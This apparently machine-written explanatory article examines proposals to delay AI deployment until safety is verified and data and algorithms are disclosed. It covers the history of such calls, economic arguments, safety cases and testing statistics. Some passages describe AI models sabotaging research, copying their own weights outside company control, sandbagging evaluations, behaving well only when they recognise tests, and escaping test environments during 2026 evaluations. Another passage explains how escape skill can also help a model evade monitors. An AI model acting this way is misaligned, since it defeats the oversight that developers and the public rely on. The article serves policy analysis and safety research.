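# Delaying AI deployment until safety is verified and data and algorithms are disclosed

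## What the proposal asks for

A recurring proposal in AI governance is that an organisation should not deploy an AI system until someone has verified that it is safe and the organisation has disclosed the data and algorithms behind it. Supporters mainly argue that some harms are hard to undo after release, and that outsiders cannot judge a system without knowing how it was made. Versions of the idea date back to at least 2017, when the debate was about systems that scored criminal defendants and job applicants. The debate has since moved largely to the language models behind chatbots.

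The proposal asks an organisation to withhold a finished AI system until someone has verified its safety and the organisation has disclosed information about its data and algorithms to the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator. Verifying safety means gathering enough evidence to conclude that the risk in a given use is below a stated level. The proposal does not specify who verifies safety, who receives the disclosure or who decides that both are complete. Several bills and plans from 2026 address the last question.

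### Models, training and evaluation

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on a great many examples, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights after each batch. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), training a language model usually begins with the simple task of predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in large and varied collections of text. The resulting model has surprisingly broad abilities, some of which its developers did not foresee. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

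The proposal would have companies disclose their data and algorithms before deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses "data" for both the material used in training and the prompts and outputs that accumulate in use, and "code" mainly for the training algorithms. These include the model's architecture (how its parts connect), the optimisation algorithm (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as how large each adjustment is). Before deployment there are no customers' prompts to disclose, so "data" in the proposal has to mean training data. Neither term includes the weights, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the trained model. A company could therefore disclose everything the proposal lists without letting anybody download its model.

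An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives two common kinds, capability evaluations and red teaming. Capability evaluations measure a model against set tasks, and the UK AI Safety Institute built some for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological hazards. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

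Developers often report such work in a system card, a document about a model's risks and the measures taken against them. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. In it, the company described its safety processes "at a high level" and conceded that its mitigations were "limited and remain brittle", according to *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), a complaint that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington non-profit, filed that month with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The complaint also listed what OpenAI had withheld, including the model's architecture and size, the computing resources, the training techniques and how the dataset was built. A system card can therefore discuss risks openly and at length without disclosing the data or algorithms.

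### Four levels of access

Deployment means putting a model to use, which a developer can do without selling it to anyone. Release, a narrower term, begins when someone outside the company gets access.

| Level | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | Yes |
| Selected partners | Outside organisations the developer has chosen | Yes, if the model stays on machines the developer controls |
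| Hosted public service | Anyone who signs up, through a chatbot or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Yes, by restricting or closing the service |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | No |

Withdrawing a model at the first three levels stops further use, but it does not undo what people have already done with the model or retrieve text and code they have copied from it. With open weights, the developer cannot stop further use either, because the copies run on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models "cannot be recalled or contained", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

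A developer can move through these levels in order. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes how this worked for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, and wider access and an API followed. The developer published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The rule "wait until the evaluations are complete" therefore applied only to publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse.

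Internal use is easy to overlook because it involves no launch. Developers now use AI systems to automate much of their own safety and oversight work. The Singapore document's research priorities include ways for outside authorities to know when internal deployments cross regulatory thresholds, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) deals only with internal use. A ban on *deployment* before verification, read literally, would cover such use. A company could run the model to test it, since it could not be evaluated otherwise, but its engineers could not use it for their ordinary work until it was verified. Most calls for delay have been about sale, commercial use or public release, and do not settle whether internal use must also wait.

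### What the word "complete" adds

Frontier developers already test models before release, but testing alone does not determine what they do after a bad or doubtful result. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers base deployment decisions on the assessed risk, with options ranging from no restrictions to no deployment at all. They expect that the right choice will often fall between these extremes, with safeguards added. A company following that advice may release a model with some questions open, provided that the safeguards match the risk. The strict form of the proposal would bar developers from deploying a model until verification is complete, even if nine-tenths of it is done.

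The proposal also makes release depend on both safety verification and disclosure, which developers usually treat separately. A company with convincing evidence of safety would have to wait if it kept its training data as a trade secret. So would a research group that had published all its data and code but had not tested the model. When GPT-4 went on sale, OpenAI had completed its own evaluations and published a system card but had not disclosed the training data, so the disclosure condition alone would have blocked the release.

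Some companies have adopted language that sounds close to the safety half of the proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment that "we should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective". It nonetheless gives that developer's framework 10 per cent on proof that the safeguards suffice, because the framework acknowledged the need for proof but supplied none, and zero on third-party checking. The word "complete" in the proposal is there largely to require that someone verify the safeguards work, rather than rely on a company's promise that they will.

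The proposal's short form does not say whether "complete" verification applies to a particular version of a model or to the product as a whole, and any rule based on it would have to specify this. Developers change hosted models after launch, so verifying each version could restart the wait with every significant update, while verifying the product once could cover a model that later changes a good deal. *Silent Updates* (2026) found, across nine AI providers, that public documents and ordinary API access were generally insufficient to confirm that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it was serving.

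### Who has asked for it, and in what form

The 2017 version of the proposal came from the AI Now Institute (2017), a research centre at New York University, which published its second annual report on 18 October. The institute's *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies* sets out its ten recommendations. Companies were to run "rigorous pre-release trials" to ensure that an AI system would not amplify biases and errors arising from its training data, algorithms or design, and could release the system once it passed. The institute also asked them to disclose their testing by publishing the methods, assumptions and results, with clear version records. For training data, it asked only for standards for tracking where datasets come from and how developers use them, and did not make this a condition of release. It went further with public agencies in fields such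 as criminal justice and welfare, saying that they should stop using "black box" systems and that such systems should at a minimum be open to public auditing, testing and review.

A group of experts and civil society organisations presented the Universal Guidelines for AI in Brussels in 2018. Under one guideline, an institution should deploy a system "only after an adequate evaluation" of its purpose, benefits and risks. Another gives people a right to know the factors, logic and techniques behind a decision that concerns them, but does not make this disclosure a condition of deployment.

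In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to impose moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems until adequate safeguards exist, according to UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021). Her report to the Human Rights Council limits the moratorium to systems that carry a high risk for human rights. It sets more detailed conditions for one technology, remote biometric recognition in public spaces (cameras that identify passers-by by their faces, for instance). Before using it, authorities would have to demonstrate compliance with privacy and data protection standards, show that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects, and carry out a further list of earlier UN recommendations. The report separately recommends transparency measures, including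 public registers and outside audits, but the general moratorium can end once adequate safeguards exist, even if algorithms remain unpublished. Bachelet comes near a disclosure condition only for governments' own use of AI, where she advises them to avoid systems that could do serious harm to human rights and that nobody can meaningfully audit.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy filed its complaint on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after the launch of GPT-4. It asked the FTC to halt OpenAI's further commercial deployment of GPT models, and to require an independent assessment and compliance with the FTC's own AI guidance before any future deployment. Of the calls described here, this is the closest to the full proposal, because the guidance covers disclosure. In 2021 the FTC had advised companies to "embrace transparency and independence", for example by publishing independent audits and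 "opening your data or source code to outside inspection". But these were suggestions, so OpenAI could have argued that it complied without opening its data or source code. The complaint criticizes OpenAI's secrecy, but its list of requested orders does not name the training data. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (2023), the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that summer that the FTC had opened an investigation. In November the Center was still asking for an order.

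The latest of these calls concerns systems that do not yet exist. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released a statement on superintelligence whose signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text and defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement would delay its development until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supports it. It does not mention data or algorithms, and requires public consent instead of disclosure.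 Unlike disclosure, public consent does not depend on the developer alone.

### Pauses, bans and recalls

The superintelligence statement and the open letter that the same institute published in March 2023 would both stop work earlier than the proposal would. The letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. People readily confuse a pause in training with a delay in deployment. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, filing its complaint the day after the letter was published, described the letter as a call to suspend further deployment and said this was exactly what it wanted from the FTC. A pause in training prevents a stronger model from being built, whereas a delay in deployment lets a company train the model and keep it in-house, where, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, someone could still steal it or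 deploy it by accident. The letter also set a minimum period, while the proposal sets conditions and no date.

Without an end date, a delay can look like a permanent ban. Bachelet's report distinguishes the two. It calls on governments to ban applications that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law, and to impose moratoriums on high-risk systems "unless and until" safeguards are in place. Signatories of the 2025 statement disagree about whether it calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text supports Russell's reading on the form, since it states what would lift the prohibition.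 But a condition that nobody can yet meet may amount to a ban in practice, and the same concern applies to the deployment proposal wherever "verified" has no agreed standard.

Recall, by contrast, applies to a model already in use. The 2023 complaint could be read as asking for either delay or recall, because GPT-4 was already on sale and a halt to "further" deployment could mean no new versions, no new customers, or an end to the existing service. The Universal Guidelines more plainly require an institution to terminate its system if human control is no longer possible. A company can do this with a hosted model by closing the service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers no equivalent for open weights. If a developer finds after publication that the risk is unacceptable, everyone else who hosts, uses or defends against the model has to take the remaining measures.

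## The argument for waiting, premise by premise

The argument for waiting rests on five premises:

1. The harm may be grave and may fall on people who did not choose the risk.
2. Some of the harm is irreversible.
3. Withholding release prevents exposure to it.
4. Waiting brings knowledge or safeguards.
5. The developer should carry the burden of proof.

Of the five premises, only the last has much to do with disclosure. A critic can oppose delay without rejecting all five. For example, they could agree that a model might do grave and irreversible harm but doubt that six more months of testing would reveal anything.

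### Grave harm to people who did not choose the risk

Safety tests on most products mainly protect the people who use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices as examples. But METR argues that a company can endanger the wider public merely by possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally. For example, a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-aided cyberattack could not have avoided the risk by choosing not to use the model behind the attack.

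The developer would not normally pay for all of that damage either. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and it gives companies a reason to release sooner than would be best for everyone. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

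Lawyers and regulators call this kind of reasoning the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares them in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), an article that rejects the strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against possible serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to that. A strong version prohibits an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". Sunstein also imagines a disclosure version, under which those who expose others to a potential risk must give them the relevant information. The proposal to delay AI deployment combines the strong version's prohibition with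 a disclosure requirement.

Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because delay carries risks too. His most familiar example is the "drug lag", in which a government that demands extensive testing of new medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. The deprived patients did not choose their risk any more than the victims of a bad drug did. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. If a released AI model helps a criminal, the victims can be identified, but few people would ever learn that a withheld model could have prevented a particular death.

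This objection defeats the strong principle as a universal rule, but it does not show that the risks on the two sides are equal. Sunstein himself says that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although the expected toll is one death. He later supports special precautions against worst cases where catastrophe is possible, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006). So a supporter of delay has to compare the harm that releasing a particular model might do with the harm of waiting. The comparison is easy if release could help someone start an epidemic and waiting would only delay a slightly better writing assistant. It is much harder for a model that could both find dangerous flaws in hospital software and help repair them.

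### Harm that is irreversible

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release. A hosted model can also be hard to withdraw, for social reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools have built their teaching around language models, it may be impossible to roll back their use, even if they turn out to harm learning.

The difficulty with this premise is that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time only moves forward, as Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility*. A patient who goes without a useful treatment for a month, for example, cannot get that month back. If all such losses count, both deploying and waiting cause irreversible losses, so irreversibility cannot favour waiting.

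One of the narrower meanings that Sunstein considers, which concerns keeping a choice open, avoids this problem. A developer that withholds a model for a month gives up that month's benefits but can still release it afterwards, whereas publishing the weights ends the choice. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value", or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974).

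The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting with the example of a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or in the next period. The owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. An owner who decides now can only compare the crops with the forest's expected value, while one who waits can learn what the forest is worth and clear it only if the crops are worth more. The option value is the gain from being able to act on that information, and an owner who ignores it will clear forests too readily.

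Option value is a weaker reason to wait than it may sound. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and one then weighs them against the costs as usual. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. Option value may also be small in practice. The OECD describes research by Bulte and colleagues on tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. If AI is similar, the dispute over how much harm a model could do matters more than the extra weight that irreversibility adds.

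Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD's example is climate policy, where a government that postpones action avoids spending money it could not recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. Similarly, withholding a model that would have saved lives results in deaths that later deployment cannot reverse. Option value therefore favours waiting most when delay only postpones the benefits and deployment could cause permanent harm.

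### Whether withholding prevents exposure

The owner in the OECD's example can count on the forest still being there at the end of the wait. A developer that withholds a model cannot be as confident that the model will do no harm in the meantime. METR describes three ways in which it could:

- Someone could steal the weights, or the secrets needed to build a similar model.
- The company's own employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons.
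- AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, could pursue goals nobody intended. They could sabotage research or copy their own weights to machines outside the company's control. METR thinks this could happen even during training.

Withholding release does not remove any of these risks. Theft is the hardest to remove. A company can end customers' misuse by closing a public service and staff misuse by stopping internal use, but METR notes that the weights can be stolen for as long as the company has them. A longer wait gives thieves more time. Secrecy adds to the risk because people outside the company may not know the model exists and so cannot prepare for it.

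In January 2025 METR was describing what agents might do, and in 2026 four large developers disclosed that their models had reached outside organisations' systems during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures.

| Developer | Date of disclosure, 2026 | Whose systems the model reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, an AI company, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
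| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations, which the company did not name |
| Meta | 5 August | One company |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies, the previous May |

These incidents complicate the proposal because they happened during evaluation, which is what a waiting period is for. Testing a model's ability to attack computers may put other people's computers at risk. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model internet access during a test by the security firm Irregular. A ban on release would not have prevented that containment failure.

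The incidents also support METR's complaint about secrecy. Google disclosed what happened in May only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. That suggests such failures are unlikely in any one run, but a company that runs so many tests can expect some.

Withholding a model can still be useful. The known incidents during testing reached a handful of organisations, while a public release can give millions of people, including criminals, access to a model. If a model can break out of a test, its developer would also want to discover that before customers have it. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms and is probably necessary, and objects only to treating it as sufficient. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights before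 building stronger models, monitor what their own staff and agents do, and disclose their policies on all of these.

A rule could therefore cover internal use as well as release. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused an internal deployment, so a company can apply such a rule to itself. Guidance published on 16 October 2026 addresses the stage before internal deployment, when companies train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set out ten voluntary practices for managing "control incidents" at that stage. In these incidents, agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has set.

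The agencies advise operators to give agents only the access their tasks require and to test the controls before relying on them. They say companies should start or resume training, evaluation or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident, companies should check that the monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. This advice amounts to a safety condition for the tests themselves, but it is voluntary, and the company's own leaders decide when the condition has been met.

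"No deployment until verified" would then need two standards. Before testing, a developer would have to show that it can contain the model. Before release, it would need evidence of how the model behaves and what people could do with it, which only testing can provide.

### Whether waiting brings knowledge or safeguards

A small example shows how much a developer must learn during a delay for it to be worthwhile. Suppose a model yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case releasing it also causes a one-time loss, L. The developer can release the model at once, or test it in the first period and release it in the second if it passes. The test catches a share, s, of harmful models and never fails a safe one.

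Releasing at once brings 20 in benefits, minus a 5 per cent chance of losing L:

Value of releasing at once = 20 − 0.05L

Waiting gives up the first 10. In the second period the model yields 10 unless it is harmful and the test has caught it, which has a probability of 0.05s. The loss occurs only if the model is harmful and the test has missed it, which has a probability of 0.05(1 − s):

Value of waiting = 10(1 − 0.05s) − 0.05(1 − s)L

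Waiting is better when its value is the larger of the two. After 0.05L cancels from both sides, the condition is 0.05sL > 10 + 0.5s. Dividing by 0.05s gives:

L > 10 + 200/s

With a perfect test (s = 1), waiting beats immediate release if the loss exceeds 210, or 21 times the benefit of one period. With a test that catches half of harmful models (s = 0.5), the loss must exceed 410. If the chance of harm were 1 per cent instead of 5, even a perfect test would be worth waiting for only if the loss exceeded 1,010.

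The developer also has a third choice, which is never to release the model. That is worth zero, and immediate release is worth less than zero once L is above 400. Adding this choice changes the result for weak tests:

| Share of harmful models caught | Release at once is best if L is | Testing first is best if L is | Never releasing is best if L is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 210 | above 210 | – |
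| 80% | below 260 | 260 to 960 | above 960 |
| 60% | below about 343 | about 343 to 485 | above 485 |
| 50% | below 400 | – | above 400 |

In this example, a test must catch just over 51 per cent of harmful models before waiting can be the best of the three choices. If it catches only half, any possible loss large enough to make waiting better than immediate release is also large enough that the developer should not release the model at all, even after a pass. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how much real tests can detect. A supporter who thinks the tests are poor and the danger is great is in effect arguing for a ban.

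The example leaves out several things that would change the result. A developer might repair a model that fails instead of scrapping it, or add safeguards during testing, and both possibilities favour waiting. Other omissions count against waiting: real tests sometimes reject safe models, a withheld model can still do harm, and a rival may release something similar in the meantime, which reduces the harm that delay prevents. The example also assumes that everyone knows the chance of harm, that a released model does all its damage before anyone can withdraw it, and that the only choices are full release and none.

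The argument's most questionable assumption may be that the developer can learn what it needs to know without releasing the model. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between independent learning, which comes from separate research, and dependent learning, which comes only from going ahead. People can learn what a forest is worth while it still stands by studying the medicinal properties of its plants. But an oil company that wants to know whether a field off the California coast holds commercial quantities of oil probably has to drill. When learning is dependent, the need for knowledge becomes a reason to go ahead at least partway rather than wait.

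Some information about AI can be obtained before release, and some comes mainly from use. Evaluators can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, but they are less likely to learn there how a chatbot affects pupils who use it for three years. Fisher and Hanemann add that the policy depends on how much development it takes to obtain the information. An oil company can drill a few exploratory wells without developing the whole field, and a developer might similarly learn a good deal from a limited release. The value of learning from use therefore supports a limited release more than it supports giving a model to everyone at once.

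They also observe that even independent knowledge usually requires somebody to pay for research. Safeguards usually need funding too. A delay during which nobody tests or improves the model has the drawbacks of waiting and few of the benefits.

### How slow should adoption be?

Acemoglu and Lensman ask what learning over time implies for a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, the sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but the longer none occurs, the less likely one becomes.

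They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and usually speeding up later. They also conclude that if the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, both because a more capable technology would do more damage and because faster growth puts more of the total benefit far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

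In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

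The pace is slow because society learns so little from a year without a disaster. With these numbers, 20 such years reduce the probability of a disaster only from 20 per cent to about 8. Under the economists' formula, with the same numbers, no sector should adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case, or the first 9 in the faster one. This result gives only limited support for withholding a model completely, because it partly reflects the choice to start the two technologies at the same quality, which means a sector gains almost nothing by switching early. The case for early use would be stronger for a model that was much better than existing tools from its first day.

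These years are not a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values they used are hugely uncertain, and they call their work a first attempt. They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. They also acknowledge that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse. People in their model don't run tests and learn only from the absence of disaster, but a good evaluation could reveal in weeks what might otherwise take decades to learn.

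The policies they examine are also narrower than the deployment proposal. One is a tax on using the technology, ideally set separately for each sector. Another, which they call a regulatory sandbox, lets sectors with low potential for harm adopt the technology freely but makes the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. The sandbox is closer to Bachelet's 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk systems than to a rule that every model must wait.

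### Who should carry the burden of proof

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side that bears it then loses. A model about which little is known is released if critics have to prove it dangerous, but withheld if the developer has to prove it safe.

The main reason for placing the burden on developers is that they have the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who dissented in 1995 when New Zealand tried to continue its case against French nuclear tests. He reasoned that where damage might be irreversible, the party causing the threat may hold most of the knowledge needed to assess it. Similarly, OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-4, but the people who complained about the model to the FTC did not. The best reason for linking disclosure to safety verification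 is that it would reduce this imbalance. It would not remove it, since outsiders might still lack the computing power and staff to check what was disclosed.

Sunstein objects that the burden of proof may be impossible to meet. He argues that no authoritative evidence shows that the possibility of serious harm is close to zero for genetically modified food, nuclear power and several other controversial activities. If a developer has to prove that nothing will go wrong, it can never release anything.

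Supporters can answer this by asking for less than certainty. Sunstein concedes that everything depends on what those who carry the burden of proof have to show. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would include technical results and facts about the organisation, such as its information security and capacity to respond to emergencies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends that developers make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. According to the paper, this would encourage release in phases, because a developer could make the case for a limited use first.

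A threshold makes the burden of proof possible to meet in principle, but someone still has to set it and judge the evidence. The developer knows the model best but is a poor candidate for either task, because it earns nothing from the model until the model passes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, which permits restrictions without requiring them. Under that reading, a regulator could hold back a model whose safety was in doubt, but would not have to hold back every model whose developer had not finished proving it safe.

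## What it would take to verify that a model is safe

A developer that must prove its model is safe needs to know what "safe" means. It can mean that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that its safeguards hold, or that it behaves as intended. Evidence for one of these claims may reveal little about the others. For example, a model that knows too little biology to help with a weapon can still deceive its users. Criminals may also get around the safeguards of a model that behaves well for its developer and use it to do harm.

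### Three claims and their evidence

To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, testers try as hard as they can to get the model to demonstrate it. If they fail, that doesn't prove the capability is absent, because they may not have tried hard enough or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Anthropic worked through hypothetical cases in which a developer can rule out neither the dangerous capability nor sandbagging.

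As models improve, developers will have to give up this claim for more of them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) suggests that developers can instead promise to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment if those protections are not ready. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model at its "High" level, which means the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm.

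The developer then has to show that the safeguards work. The evidence comes mainly from red teams that attack the safeguards with as much skill and patience as real attackers would. Sharma reports in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* that people can still get around the safeguards of many models, though some take persistence. Such testing is therefore useful for estimating how much effort an attack takes. Safeguards that stop a curious teenager may not stop a well-funded laboratory, so the developer has to state whom they are meant to stop.

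The claim that a model behaves as intended is the hardest to support, because it covers situations that nobody has tested. OpenAI writes that models increasingly work in environments unlike those used in training, and that it can be hard to be sure how they will act there. OpenAI also wants models to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. A test can check this only if the model does not recognise it as a test.

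People may also be unable to judge the behaviour they see. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers systems whose work is too advanced for a person to assess efficiently. It examines a training method in which two AI systems debate the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a human judge's verdict. The method is meant to teach the systems honesty, because each can expose the other's errors. The sketch sets out the gaps in this argument and the research needed to fill them, so for now it is a plan for getting evidence.

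### A safety case from claim to evidence

A safety case is an argument that connects these kinds of evidence to a conclusion. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The main claim therefore has to specify a system, a setting and a level of risk that somebody has decided to accept.

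On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards according to the results. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, but they show what a safety case for an AI model might contain.

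Suppose the main claim is that a training run can continue without unacceptable risk to anyone outside the company. The technical part of the guidelines can be arranged as support for it as follows:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not encourage harmful behaviour | Manual and automated reviews of the training tasks, graders that penalise cheating, tests of the model's behaviour | The model behaves well only because it recognises the tests |
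| A model that attempts something harmful cannot leave its test environment | Repeated attacks on the environment and the computers that host it | The attackers have missed a weakness |
| Someone will notice a harmful attempt and stop it | A monitor that catches most known kinds of misbehaviour, and alerts that pause the run if nobody responds | The misbehaviour is of a new kind |

Each supporting claim needs its own argument. For the second claim, OpenAI would have to show that a model in training cannot reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several barriers. Sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the whole computer cluster off from the internet. To gather evidence that these barriers work, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through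 them.

That evidence also depends on the attacking models being about as capable as the model the barriers have to contain. A new model may be stronger than any earlier one, so the September guidelines have red teams attack the system with checkpoints, which are versions of the new model saved during training. But a checkpoint from the middle of a run may be weaker than the finished model.

The case also has to explain how the protections work together. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, an undetected escape should happen in one run out of 100,000. But if the skill that gets a model out of the sandbox also helps it avoid the monitor, the rate could be close to one in 1,000.

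OpenAI's guidelines include a procedure for finding such errors. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. The company must also have a plan to pause affected runs if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the argument.

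All the people with a veto work for OpenAI, which limits how far outsiders can rely on the result. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they depend on a list of risks, which may be incomplete. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

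### How many successful tests are enough?

Even a well-designed test can only rule out failures above a certain rate. Suppose that a model fails on an unknown share, p, of requests, and that testers try n requests chosen independently of one another. The chance that they see no failures is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The testers want to know how large p could be without making their clean result very surprising. By the usual convention, they find the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

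(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the formula the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on no more than about 1 per cent of requests. The table applies the formula to a service that handles a billion requests a day.

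| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Three million clean tests are thus compatible with a thousand failures a day. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were only rude answers, but even one answer that enabled an epidemic would be a catastrophe.

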